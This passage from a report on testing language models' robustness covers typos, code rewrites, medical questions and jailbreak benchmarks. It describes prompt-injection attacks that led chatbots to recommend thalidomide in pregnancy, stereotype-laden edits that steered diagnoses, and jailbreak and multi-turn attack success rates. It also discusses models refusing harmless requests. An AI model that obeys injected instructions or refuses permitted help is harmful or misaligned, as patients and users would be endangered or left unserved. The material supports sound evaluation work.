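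Some typos in GSM8K problems also change the right answer, as when a swap turns 14 apples into 41. In Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' tests on four smaller models, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when the swap affected a number, compared with 33% otherwise. They treat this as evidence that models depend on numbers they can't recover, but it is also a reason to exclude problems with altered numbers. Swapped letters lowered GPT-5.4's GSM8K score by 15 points without reasoning and 23 with it, but some of the answers marked wrong may be correct for the altered problems.

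They also asked GPT-4o to work step by step in its visible reply. On 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters, this raised its accuracy from 40% to 70%. Accuracy without typos rose even more, from 42% to 90%, so the drop caused by typos grew from 2 points to 20. Measured only by this drop, GPT-4o became less robust, even though it solved 30 more of the altered problems.

### Programs with new inputs, names and comments

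Tests on code avoid much of the trouble with labels, because the tester can run the altered program to get the right answer. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave models short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark, and asked what each function would return for a given input.

Their most striking result is GPT-5.2's drop of 19.5 points, from 99.12% on 684 original programs to 79.61% on the same programs with ten new inputs each. A new input has a new right answer, so this tests whether the model can answer a different question about the same program, and isn't a perturbation in the sense used for AdvGLUE. In two other tests, they rewrote the code without changing what it does or renamed its variables, both of which keep the right answer the same. In a further test, they kept the original programs and inputs but used a longer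 prompt that told the model to track data types and consider error messages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | New inputs | Rewritten code | Renamed variables | Original with longer prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |

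(For the two columns on altered code, the researchers used a slightly larger set of programs, on which original accuracy was within half a point of the figures shown.)

GPT-5.2's score fell to between 76% and 80% with every change the researchers made, even when they changed only the prompt. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, in which case the 20-point drop would reflect contamination more than fragility. Spiess and colleagues did find that the longer prompt led GPT-5.2 to predict errors that don't occur, but only in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

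GPT-5.2's mistakes on new inputs were also concentrated in certain programs. It got all ten inputs right for 56% of the programs, compared with about 10% if its errors had been spread evenly.

Surprisingly, GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, beat GPT-5.2. Spiess and colleagues suggest that compressing the model made it generalise better, but the default settings may be a simpler explanation. They ran each model with its defaults, and GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. A programmer's post on the Japanese site Qiita, *GPT-5 の Reasoning.effort に何が指定できるか?*, reports from a test of the interface that GPT-5 Nano's default is "medium". If that is right, GPT-5 Nano reasoned through the problems before answering, while GPT-5.2 answered immediately.

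*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of coding tests, also asked models to predict what programs return. It restructured the code or added misleading comments, misleading print statements or a plausible but wrong hint about the answer, none of which changes what the program returns. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 99.5% on the original programs and lost nothing on average after the changes, while GPT-4o without reasoning lost 20.7%.

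That 20.7% is not directly comparable with GPT-5.2's 19.5 points. The published figures are consistent with a test set of 208 programs and a drop measured as a percentage of the original score. If so, GPT-4o fell about 15 percentage points, from 73.1% to about 58%.

### Where the evidence on reasoning agrees

The next table shows the main results on both scales. The alterations differ in kind and severity, so rows can be compared only within the same test.

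| Test | Model | Reasoning | Accuracy before and after (%) | Points lost | Share of original score lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbouring-key typos | GPT-5.4 | Off | 90.8 → 81.5 | 9.3 | 10% |
| Neighbouring-key typos | GPT-5.4 | High | 90.5 → 75.8 | 14.7 | 16% |
| Rewritten code | GPT-5.2 | Probably off | 99.2 → 76.4 | 22.8 | 23% |
| Rewritten code | GPT-5 Nano | Probably medium | 97.2 → 87.9 | 9.3 | 10% |
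| Misleading and restructured code | GPT-4o | Off | 73.1 → 57.9 | 15.1 | 21% |
| Misleading and restructured code | GPT-5 | On | 99.5 → 99.5 | 0 | 0% |

Reasoning models do best when the altered input still contains everything they need. For example, a model can still trace code line by line despite a misleading comment. Similarly, o4-mini had little trouble with Golsefid's arithmetic problems when typos and irrelevant sentences were added, and the test included only problems whose numbers stayed intact. In the typing-error results, however, losses were larger with reasoning on, perhaps partly because some typos destroyed information the answer depended on. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 also lost more with reasoning on in HellaSwag and BoolQ, which depend much less on exact numbers.

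The favourable evidence from Gao and colleagues comes from comparing different models, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from those of age, size and training. The seven models they tested with reasoning lost 4.6% on average and the nine without it lost 21.5%, but there are exceptions in both groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning lost 6.7%, about the same as the newer Claude Sonnet 4 with it. Qwen3-235B with reasoning lost 27.6% when the comments were misleading, more than GPT-4o did. Only Zhu, Zhang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in one model, and they used 400 questions. Running GPT-5.2 on the rewritten programs at several reasoning settings would be an inexpensive way to test the effect further.

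These code and typing tests don't use AdvGLUE or PromptAttack, so they can't extend the series of scores that began in 2021. The newest models Liu and colleagues tested on AdvGLUE items are the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and Qwen3, from 2025. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to developers, but none of the studies discussed here tested either model.

### Retesting after an update

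A robustness score applies only to the model version, prompt and settings that were tested. The clinic should therefore request a dated version by name and record everything else that could affect the answers, including the reasoning setting, because defaults can differ between models. According to the Qiita post, GPT-5 mini defaults to "medium" reasoning effort, so a clinic that switched from it to GPT-5.2 without specifying a setting would unintentionally turn reasoning off.

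Results can change with the interface as well as the model. OpenAI warns that, from GPT-6.2 onwards, its interface discards the model's earlier reasoning if the customer's software edits previous messages in a conversation, which can make answers worse. A test that sends each message in a fresh conversation would miss this.

A model also needs retesting when its prompt changes. A longer prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score on unaltered programs by 23 points. Gao and colleagues used three wordings of each task and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could rank anywhere from 3rd to 18th depending on the wording.

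To make retesting easier, the clinic can keep a fixed regression set, such as 500 real messages and an altered version of each, with labels that nurses have checked. One run takes 1,000 calls. Suppose a new version correctly answers 30 altered messages that the old one got wrong, but misses 45 that the old one got right. Accuracy on the altered messages falls by three percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.4 points, so the drop is too small to show whether the new version is worse overall. The 45 new errors are still worth reading individually, because even a few urgent messages filed as routine could be a reason not to switch. Running the old version twice would show how many answers change without an update.

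The clinic also has to decide in advance how large a drop in performance it will accept. Golsefid defines a model's "collapse point" as the mildest level of alteration at which accuracy falls below 80% of its original value. A sorter that starts at 95% accuracy could drop to 76% without reaching its collapse point, which is far too lenient for urgent messages. A limit on the number of urgent messages filed as routine would suit the clinic better.

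A regression set mostly catches old failures that return. A new version can have weaknesses that no message in the set triggers, so testers also need to run a new adaptive search after a major update.

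## Tests in medicine and other safety-critical domains

AdvGLUE and PromptAttack use film reviews, question pairs and short passages of news or encyclopedia text, where one extra letter rarely matters. In a medical message, one extra letter can turn "There is no chest pain" into "There is now chest pain". Anyone testing a model for a clinic therefore has to reconsider which edits leave the correct answer unchanged, who decides what that answer is, and how much each kind of error should count.

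### When one character changes the right answer

Suppose a patient writes to the clinic from the earlier example: "I took 2 paracetamol tablets an hour ago and still have a headache." A nurse would probably file this as routine. A program that makes typos or swaps words could alter it in any of these ways:

| Edit | Right label afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| "paracetamol" → "paracetmol" | Routine |
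| "paracetamol" → "acetaminophen" | Routine, because both names refer to the same drug |
| "2" → "3" | Probably routine, but a nurse should decide |
| "2" → "20" | Urgent, because the patient may have taken an overdose |

Each edit changes one of the message's 13 words, or 7.7%, so all four meet the 15% limit used for AdvGLUE and PromptAttack. BERTScore, which averages over all the words, can't reliably separate them either. A stricter limit wouldn't help, because adding a single zero is already as small as an edit can be, and the limit would exclude the harmless change of drug name first.

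Keeping the label "routine" for the message about 20 tablets would lower the attack success rate (ASR) of a sorter that ignores numbers, even though that sorter is more dangerous than one that takes them into account.

Whether an edit preserves the answer also depends on the question. One exam question in *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-year-old boy with severe bone pain and no chest pain, and asks for the cause. The answer is sickle cell disease, and changing "no" to "now" would not change it. But if the question were how urgently the boy needs treatment, the answer could change, because chest pain in a child with sickle cell disease can be a sign of a life-threatening complication.

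A tester can stop the program from altering numbers, units, negations, drug names and words such as "left" and "right". The remaining edits are then less likely to change the correct answer, but the details that matter most in a clinic go untested. Edits to those details belong in a separate set, for which experts write new labels and the tester checks that the model changes its answer when it should. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026) describes a related test that uses treatment guidelines. The researchers wrote 500 patient cases in 12 areas of medicine, gave each model an authentic guideline excerpt and a maliciously altered one, and had it choose the more trustworthy of the two. A model that overlooks small changes would do badly on such a test.

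Ordinary annotators may not know that acetaminophen is paracetamol, or how many tablets are dangerous, so the clinic needs nurses to label the altered messages. Two nurses should label each message independently, without seeing the original or the model's answer. They will sometimes disagree. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) cites a comparison of chatbots in which the three orthodontists who supplied the reference answers agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa 0.49). If the nurses can't agree on a message, it has no single correct label, and the tester should leave it out of the ASR.

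### SelfPrompt: test items made from domain facts

Expert time is expensive, so Pei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SelfPrompt*, tried to get labels from a knowledge graph instead. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation (or predicate) and an object. The method has five steps:

1. Take a fact, such as (Alan Turing, field of work, logic), and randomly assign it one of three labels. For "true", leave the fact alone. For "entity error", replace the subject or object, for example "logic" with "opera". For "predicate error", replace the relation, for example with "position played on team".
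2. Turn the result into a sentence, using either a fixed template or the model under test.
3. Ask the same model to paraphrase the sentence so that it keeps its meaning but should get a different label. This prompt closely resembles PromptAttack's, and can also include five examples.
4. Discard paraphrases that are not fluent enough or not similar enough to the original.
5. Have the model classify the original and altered sentences, and compare its accuracy on the two.

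The filter in step 4 converts a paraphrase's perplexity into a fluency score, which must exceed 0.69, and the cosine similarity between its vector and the original sentence's vector into a fidelity score, which must exceed 0.60. By the formulas, a paraphrase passes if its perplexity is below about 74 and its cosine similarity is above about 0.90. Pei and colleagues chose these thresholds after looking at the scores of small samples, but they don't report checking whether people would still give the accepted paraphrases the original label.

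They tested eight models on three knowledge graphs: T-REx (general facts from Wikipedia), UMLS (medical concepts) and WikiBio (biology). They gave each model 1,000 altered sentences per graph under each of four settings, which differed in how the sentences were written and whether the attack prompt included examples. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after alteration, averaged over the four settings.

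| Model | General facts | Medicine | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | 56.0 → 53.2 | 43.0 → 40.4 | 44.0 → 40.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 63.3 → 59.2 | 43.1 → 38.2 | 44.9 → 40.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.9 → 52.1 | 40.3 → 39.3 | 48.5 → 41.3 |
| Phi-3-small | 60.4 → 59.3 | 45.3 → 42.0 | 43.5 → 41.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6 → 30.8 | 33.1 → 32.7 | 30.3 → 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.9 → 45.7 | 45.8 → 42.2 | 45.7 → 42.5 |
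| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 → 60.0 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 49.3 → 52.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 → 47.3 | 48.6 → 44.2 | 46.9 → 49.2 |

Pei and colleagues' main finding is that results on general facts do not reliably hold for specialised ones. In the Gemma2 and Phi-3 families, the larger model had the higher robust accuracy in all eight comparisons on general facts, but in only seven of 16 on medicine and biology. A clinic that picked the larger model for its score on general facts might therefore not get better robust accuracy on medical ones.

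However, the test measures knowledge at least as much as robustness. Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on medicine than on general facts before any alteration, and the alteration lowered it by only another five. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 33% everywhere, which is what random guessing among three labels would get, so there was little room for the alteration to lower its accuracy.

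Some of the labels may also be impossible to work out from the sentence alone, because they depend on which change the program made. "Aspirin causes headaches" could come from "Aspirin treats headaches" with the wrong relation, or from "Dehydration causes headaches" with the wrong subject. A random replacement can also produce a true statement. Pei and colleagues describe no expert check that would catch either problem.

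Their overall robustness score is harder still to defend. With $A_O$ for accuracy on the original sentences and $A_A$ for accuracy on the altered ones, it is

$$R = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot A_A\cdot\left(1-\frac{A_O^{1.7}}{1.7}\right)\right)$$

The formula for $R$ penalises high original accuracy. A model that answered every question correctly before and after alteration would score 0.60, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.66 in one setting on general facts with about 60% accuracy. The accuracies before and after alteration are much more informative than $R$.

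### Misleading and false details in clinical questions

Ness and colleagues used 1,181 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four open models trained on medical text. GPT-4 added patient details such as income, origin or habits to the questions, to steer the tested model towards a wrong answer by appealing to stereotypes. After each failed attempt, GPT-4 received the tested model's reasoning and confidence scores and tried again, up to five times.

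In the question about the boy with bone pain, GPT-4 added that his family was poor, that his parents were immigrants who believed in herbal remedies, and that relatives had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. GPT-3.5 then changed its answer from sickle cell disease to a milder blood condition. Across all the questions, accuracy fell with each additional attempt, but by less each time. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still performed about as well as the average human test-taker, who scores 76.6%.

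The attack was supposed to add only medically irrelevant details. But a family history of thalassaemia is relevant to diagnosing a child's blood disorder, and it takes a doctor to confirm that the blood test results still point to sickle cell disease. Doctors on the team reviewed ten successful attacks that GPT-4 had ranked highest and picked four for closer study. The accuracy figures for the full set therefore depend mostly on whether GPT-4 followed its instruction to keep the correct answer unchanged.

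Ness and colleagues also checked whether individual successes could be due to chance. They wrote 30 control versions of a question, replacing the misleading details with harmless ones of the same length and grammar, such as parents who were researchers and a well-nourished child. They measured how much each version changed the probability of the correct answer. In the sickle cell case, none of the 30 controls changed it as much as the attack did. The p-values for the other cases ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, so even some of the hand-picked successes may have had little to do with the stereotypes. Other testers could use this control to separate the effect of a text's content from the effect of adding any text.

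Reading the model's explanation is not a reliable safeguard, because in 10% to 20% of the successful attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the explanation mentioned none of the added details.

Allaf and Ozcan avoided some of the labelling difficulty by asking about things that don't exist. Of their 100 orthodontics questions, 45 included an invented item, such as a fictitious bracket system named among real ones. An answer that describes the invented item in detail must be wrong, so no expert has to judge it. They put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Errors that could change a patient's treatment appeared in 60 of 225 responses to questions with an invented item (26.7%) and in five of 275 responses to the others (1.8%).

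Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules, which counted the most common serious error, a made-up treatment protocol, only on questions that contained an invention. The 26.7% is also not an ASR, because the questions had no unaltered versions that the models had first answered correctly. Pairing each question with a version that names a real product would allow a fairer comparison.

### Injected instructions in medical advice

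In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested a more direct attack. They simulated conversations between a patient and a model in 12 scenarios and added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. In one scenario, the instructions told the model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. For the most dangerous recommendations, the added text included invented studies or guidelines.

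The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 without one. When there was an injection, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it every time, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 conversations. In 75 of the 108 conversations with an injection, the recommendation persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

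The researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, with the instructions hidden in the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five conversations, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. These samples show that the attack can work on stronger models, but they are too small to rank the models, since the exact 95% confidence interval for five out of five is 48% to 100%. The main experiment also provides less evidence than its 108 conversations suggest, because they repeat the same 12 scenarios.

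The 94.4% success rate assumes that an attacker already has some control over the text between patient and model, for example through a malicious browser extension, so it doesn't measure the risk in an ordinary consultation. It also can't be compared with an ASR for typos, because the injected text is openly meant to change the answer.

Five clinicians graded the scenarios by harm, but the published results for two of the grades appear to be swapped. Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 conversations in the "extremely high" group and 42 of 45 in the "high" group. But they list five extremely high scenarios and four high ones, and with nine conversations per scenario, the groups should have 45 and 36 conversations respectively. The extremely high rate was probably 42 of 45, or 93.3%, instead of the reported 91.7%.

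### How closely the tests resemble practice

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 medical robustness studies available by September 2025. Only 11 (33%) used situations that a clinician could plausibly meet in routine work. Experts in the relevant field took part in 19 (58%), but the reviewers judged only eight of those 19 plausible. Nearly all the studies tested isolated prompts, whereas doctors revise a diagnosis as new information arrives.

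The reviewers most often judged a study implausible because it deliberately deceived the model, for example by asking it to explain why a wrong answer is right. Studies they classed as implausible for this reason include *MedFuzz*, an earlier version of Lee and colleagues' injection study, and a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, whose title describes models as "highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks". Such studies are useful to a clinic worried about attackers, but they reveal little about how often its own staff will get wrong answers. Chang and colleagues accept that both kinds of testing are needed. The reviewers may have slightly understated expert involvement, since they recorded none for *MedFuzz*, although doctors reviewed some of that study's results.

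All the clinical results above come from simulations, and none of the measured rates is for a flagship model released in 2026. None of the studies measured harm to patients.

### Classifying research papers and financial news

In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) replaced one disease with another in the text. This edit would change the answer to most clinical questions, but their task was to identify how a study was done, and a case-control study of colorectal cancer is still a case-control study if the text says bladder cancer. Identifying study designs matters to medicine because researchers who combine the evidence on a treatment need to find all the relevant trials.

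The hardest test replaced every disease, drug, body part and similar term with another of the same type, then randomly deleted, inserted or swapped words. The test set had 33,205 articles. The table compares four ways of training the classifier. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls when the classifier misses correct labels or adds wrong ones.

| Training | ASR (%) | F1, original | F1, altered |
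| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 25.41 | 0.668 | 0.573 |
| Topic penalty | 25.31 | 0.671 | 0.576 |
| Masked terms | 20.55 | 0.668 | 0.601 |
| Both | 19.94 | 0.671 | 0.604 |

Masking replaced medical terms with generic category names in half of the training articles. The topic penalty discouraged the classifier from relying on an article's subject. Masking accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and neither method reduced the F1 score on unaltered articles. Even with both methods, the classifier lost about one in five of the labels it originally got right.

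Ming and colleagues did not search for edits that would fool this classifier, so the 19.94% is not a worst case. Their ASR counts labels that the classifier loses but not wrong labels that it adds. Random deletion could also remove a word such as "randomized", which may be the only sign of the study's design. The classifier is a small model trained on scientific papers, so the figures can't predict how a general-purpose chatbot would do.

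Outside medicine, Xiao and colleagues ran PWWS, an older word-replacement attack, on five language models. It succeeded on 79.4% of the financial news sentences, 70.3% of the film reviews and 54.9% of the general news items. Financial text may be more fragile because its sentiment often depends on a few words, but this also makes the labels less certain. Their example at the start of this report replaces "discussions" with "debates", and a trader might read "discussions" as calmer. People who know the market would have to judge such edits.

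The evidence is much thinner in other fields. Xu and colleagues cite industrial control as a reason for robustness testing but test only on GLUE tasks. The familiar examples of misread road signs involve image classifiers. None of the studies discussed here reports an ASR for a language model in law, industrial control or driving. Medical results can't fill that gap, because the small edits that matter differ between fields. In a plant, deleting one character from "Close valve 12" gives "Close valve 2", which may shut off the wrong pipe.

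### Weighting errors by harm

Allaf and Ozcan show how much the choice of errors to count can change a result. Of their 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one unsupported claim or citation, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that could alter treatment. The gap between the best and worst models was 27 percentage points on the broader count and six on the narrower one. The broader count mostly reflected how many references a model gave. Llama 3.3 averaged 10.8 citations per response and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.0. In 78 responses, the only fault was a citation that the software had failed to look up.

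After the main analysis, the two researchers decided for themselves which errors were serious. They also tried six definitions of a serious error, and the broad count was 2.1 to 7.9 times the serious one. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a single error rate clearly doesn't show how many errors are serious.

The clinic can give each kind of error a weight before it runs the test. Average harm per altered message is then

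$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w\big(y_i, f(\tilde{x}_i,T)\big)$$

where $w$ is zero for a right answer and otherwise depends on both the correct label and the model's answer. Suppose the clinic counts an urgent message filed as routine as 50 times as bad as the opposite error, and tests two sorters on 1,000 altered messages, 50 of them urgent.

| | Sorter A | Sorter B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent messages filed as routine | 2 | 10 |
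| Routine messages filed as urgent | 60 | 20 |
| Robust accuracy | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Average harm | 0.16 | 0.52 |

Sorter B has the higher robust accuracy but does more than three times as much harm. The clinic's staff don't have to agree on the exact weight. With $w$ for a missed emergency and 1 for a false alarm, the sorters do equal harm when $2w + 60 = 10w + 20$, which gives $w = 5$. Sorter A is better for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. Publishing the four error counts lets readers apply their own weights.

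Comparing $H$ for the original and altered messages shows how much of the harm comes from the alterations. The clinic should keep a separate limit on missed emergencies, because with a weight of 50, avoiding 50 false alarms would offset one missed emergency.

The miss rates are the most important numbers in the table but also the least certain, because the test included only 50 urgent messages. Two misses out of 50 is 4%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. For ten misses, it runs from 10% to 34%. The clinic should therefore test far more urgent messages than it would normally receive, perhaps 500, measure the two error rates separately, and then combine them using the real share of urgent messages. This would make the estimate more precise without exaggerating how common emergencies are.

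## Tests of refusals and of injected instructions

If someone asks the clinic's message sorter for help making a poison, the model should refuse rather than answer "urgent" or "routine". It can word a refusal in many ways, and it can also give partial or useless help, so a jailbreak test needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether each reply is harmful. The inputs come from a list of forbidden requests, called seed prompts. An attack method then disguises each request, for example as part of a role-play.

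Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, count a jailbreak as successful only if the reply both breaks the safety policy and gives the attacker what the request asked for. (Xiuyuan Chen, the lead author, is not the Chen who led RL-ATTACK.) For $n$ forbidden requests $h_i$, with $r_i$ for the model's reply to the disguised version of $h_i$,

$$\text{Jailbreak success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[r_i \text{ breaks the policy}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[r_i \text{ fulfils } h_i]$$

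Unlike the attack success rate (ASR) for wrong answers, this formula divides by all the requests, including those the model would have fulfilled without any disguise. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3-8B complied with 39% of forbidden questions asked plainly. GCG, the white-box attack, had a success rate of 51%, so it added only 12 percentage points. Three popular jailbreak prompts from a public website scored between 0% and 2%, so these disguises made the model refuse more often.

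### The main jailbreak benchmarks

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, gave researchers shared lists of requests and shared judges. HarmBench compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that no attack worked on every model and no model withstood every attack. Its judge is a version of Llama-2-13B fine-tuned to recognise harmful replies. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on a similar topic, and its judge is a general-purpose model with custom instructions.

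Three later benchmarks are larger or cover newer models. Chu and colleagues' *JailbreakRadar* compares attack methods under the same settings, while *TeleAI-Safety* also includes 29 defences. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Forbidden requests | Models | Judge | Attempts | Main result |
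| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JailbreakRadar | 160 in 16 categories | 9 | GPT-4-Turbo | Up to 50 rewrites per request for most automatic attacks | The strongest attack succeeded on 87% of requests on average |
| TeleAI-Safety | 342 in 12 categories | 14 | Choice of 19 evaluation methods | Depends on the attack | Weaknesses differ between models, and safety trades off against usefulness |
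| AILuminate v0.5 | 1,200 in 12 categories | 39 | One language model with custom instructions | One rewrite per request for each type of attack | Safe replies fell from 79.9% to 60.1% |

The strongest attack in Chu and colleagues' comparison was an automated search that starts from a hand-written prompt. It succeeded on every request to DeepSeek-V3 and on 55% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, its lowest rate on any model. But a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model reduced its success rate to zero. Attacks in which a second model rewrites the request after reading the target's replies had lower success rates without defences, but two of them succeeded more than 15% of the time against each of the eight defences tested. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a published figure is for a model alone or for a product with filters.

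AILuminate measures how much worse a system does under attack. The tester sends the 1,200 requests unaltered, then sends disguised versions of the same requests, and has the same judge label both sets of replies. The difference in the share of safe replies is the Resilience Gap:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = 79.9\% - 60.1\% \approx 19.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The gap alone can't distinguish a system that complies with every request from one that refuses them all, because it is zero for both. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both scores along with the gap. They also convert the scores into grades relative to a reference system. Of the 39 systems, 29 dropped one grade under attack, six dropped two and four kept the same grade. The grades are lenient, since a system can give unsafe replies to 23% of prompts and still be graded "Good" under the cut-offs on MLCommons' *Jailbreak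 T2T Benchmark v0.5* page.

The score under attack is an average over all the attack types, including one that had almost no effect. An attacker who can try several types would choose whichever works best on the target, so the average understates the danger. Buyers also can't look up a particular model, because MLCommons tested only open-weight models and withheld their names.

MLCommons describes version 0.5 as a draft release, and Goel and colleagues planned version 1.0 for early 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) published a taxonomy of single-turn attacks and said the taxonomy was not a benchmark release.

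### Several turns, and the cost of a jailbreak

Most of these tests send each disguised request as a single message, but an attacker can continue the conversation after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models with both single messages and conversations. Jailbreaks of Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single messages and 73% of the time in conversations. The success rate rose from a few percent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4 and to between 11% and 16% for the Claude models.

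Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than with single messages, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversational success rate of all the models, about 8%. Extra turns shouldn't make an attacker less successful, since he could open with the single message. The two tests must therefore have used different attacks or requests, so the gap between their results isn't due only to persistence. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the conversational success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast, which was 88% without it.

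*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures a model's resistance to jailbreaks by the cost of finding one. The nonprofit ran 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques against each of four models and counted a combination as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. It says these two models "did not fail once", but this refers only to universal jailbreaks, so an attack that worked on 70% of the requests would not have counted as a failure.

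A success rate also counts every harmful reply equally. To address this, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a way to rate individual jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft gives a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four questions: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The draft concentrates on cyberattacks. The forum is collecting comments on it and advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

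### When the judge is wrong

Goel and colleagues tested AILuminate's judge on replies to disguised requests, where the correct label for each reply was already known. It labelled 17.1% of the harmful replies as safe and 29.7% of the safe replies as harmful. At those rates, a system that gave only safe replies would score 70.3%. The 39 systems averaged 79.9% without an attack, so the judge must make fewer mistakes on replies to ordinary requests.

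This difference could account for much of the Resilience Gap. If the measured error rates hold for the 39 systems, the true share of safe replies under attack is

$$\frac{60.1 - 17.1}{70.3 - 17.1} \approx 81\%$$

That is about the same as the score without an attack. The true score without an attack may be higher than 79.9%, because the judge probably mislabels some safe replies there too, so the two true scores may still differ. Calculating the difference would also require the judge's error rates on ordinary requests. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than they would accept for version 1.0.

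A judge's errors matter even more when they favour one model over another. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges label more than five million replies from 25 models under ten attacks. The jailbreak success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points depending on the attack, and by up to 24 depending on the model.

Beyer and colleagues also re-examined OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 forbidden requests, estimating the counts from a published chart. According to the automatic judge's labels, o1 resisted 274 requests (87.5%) and Sonnet resisted 247 (78.9%), a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). Human labels showed that the judge had underestimated both models' resistance, Sonnet's by more. With those labels, the figures were 92% for o1 and 90% for Sonnet, a difference that chance could easily explain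 (p ≈ 0.38).

A larger seed set would narrow the margin of error but would not correct a biased judge. With Chu and colleagues' 160 questions, the margin is nearly eight percentage points for a success rate of 50%.

Test results also depend on the settings for generating replies. Most tests make the model choose the most probable next token at every step, which gives the same reply each time. A chatbot's replies normally vary, and Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that a model can look safe in such tests yet produce harmful text a significant fraction of the time in ordinary use. A tester should therefore collect several replies to each prompt under the settings that customers will use.

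However, every additional reply gives the judge another chance to wrongly count a reply as a success. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend that people check the replies counted as successes, and that they check a sample of perhaps 100 for each new attack or defence.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has a jailbreak success rate of zero but is useless, so testers also need harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest contains 250 such prompts, including a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Beyer and colleagues estimate that o1 answered 232 of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 222. The difference is too small to rule out chance (p ≈ 0.12).

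Some larger sets contain requests that a careful developer might want the model to refuse, so refusing them may not be an error. One example asks for a message resembling a phishing email so that the user can learn the warning signs. Beyer and colleagues add that many papers proposing defences test whether the model keeps its general abilities but not whether it starts refusing harmless requests.

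Scale AI's *Fortress* gives each model it tests one score for harmful content and another for unnecessary refusals. Experts wrote more than 1,000 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt. A panel of language models judges the replies using a separate list of criteria for each prompt. The leaderboard ranks models by the harmful-content score and shows the refusal score in brackets, so readers who look only at the ranking could choose a model that refuses too much.

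Unnecessary refusals can be dangerous in a medical service. Patients write about overdoses, self-harm and swallowed chemicals, and these messages can resemble forbidden requests. The clinic should include such messages in its test set and count the refusals, even if the model has resisted jailbreaks very well.

### Obeying planted instructions

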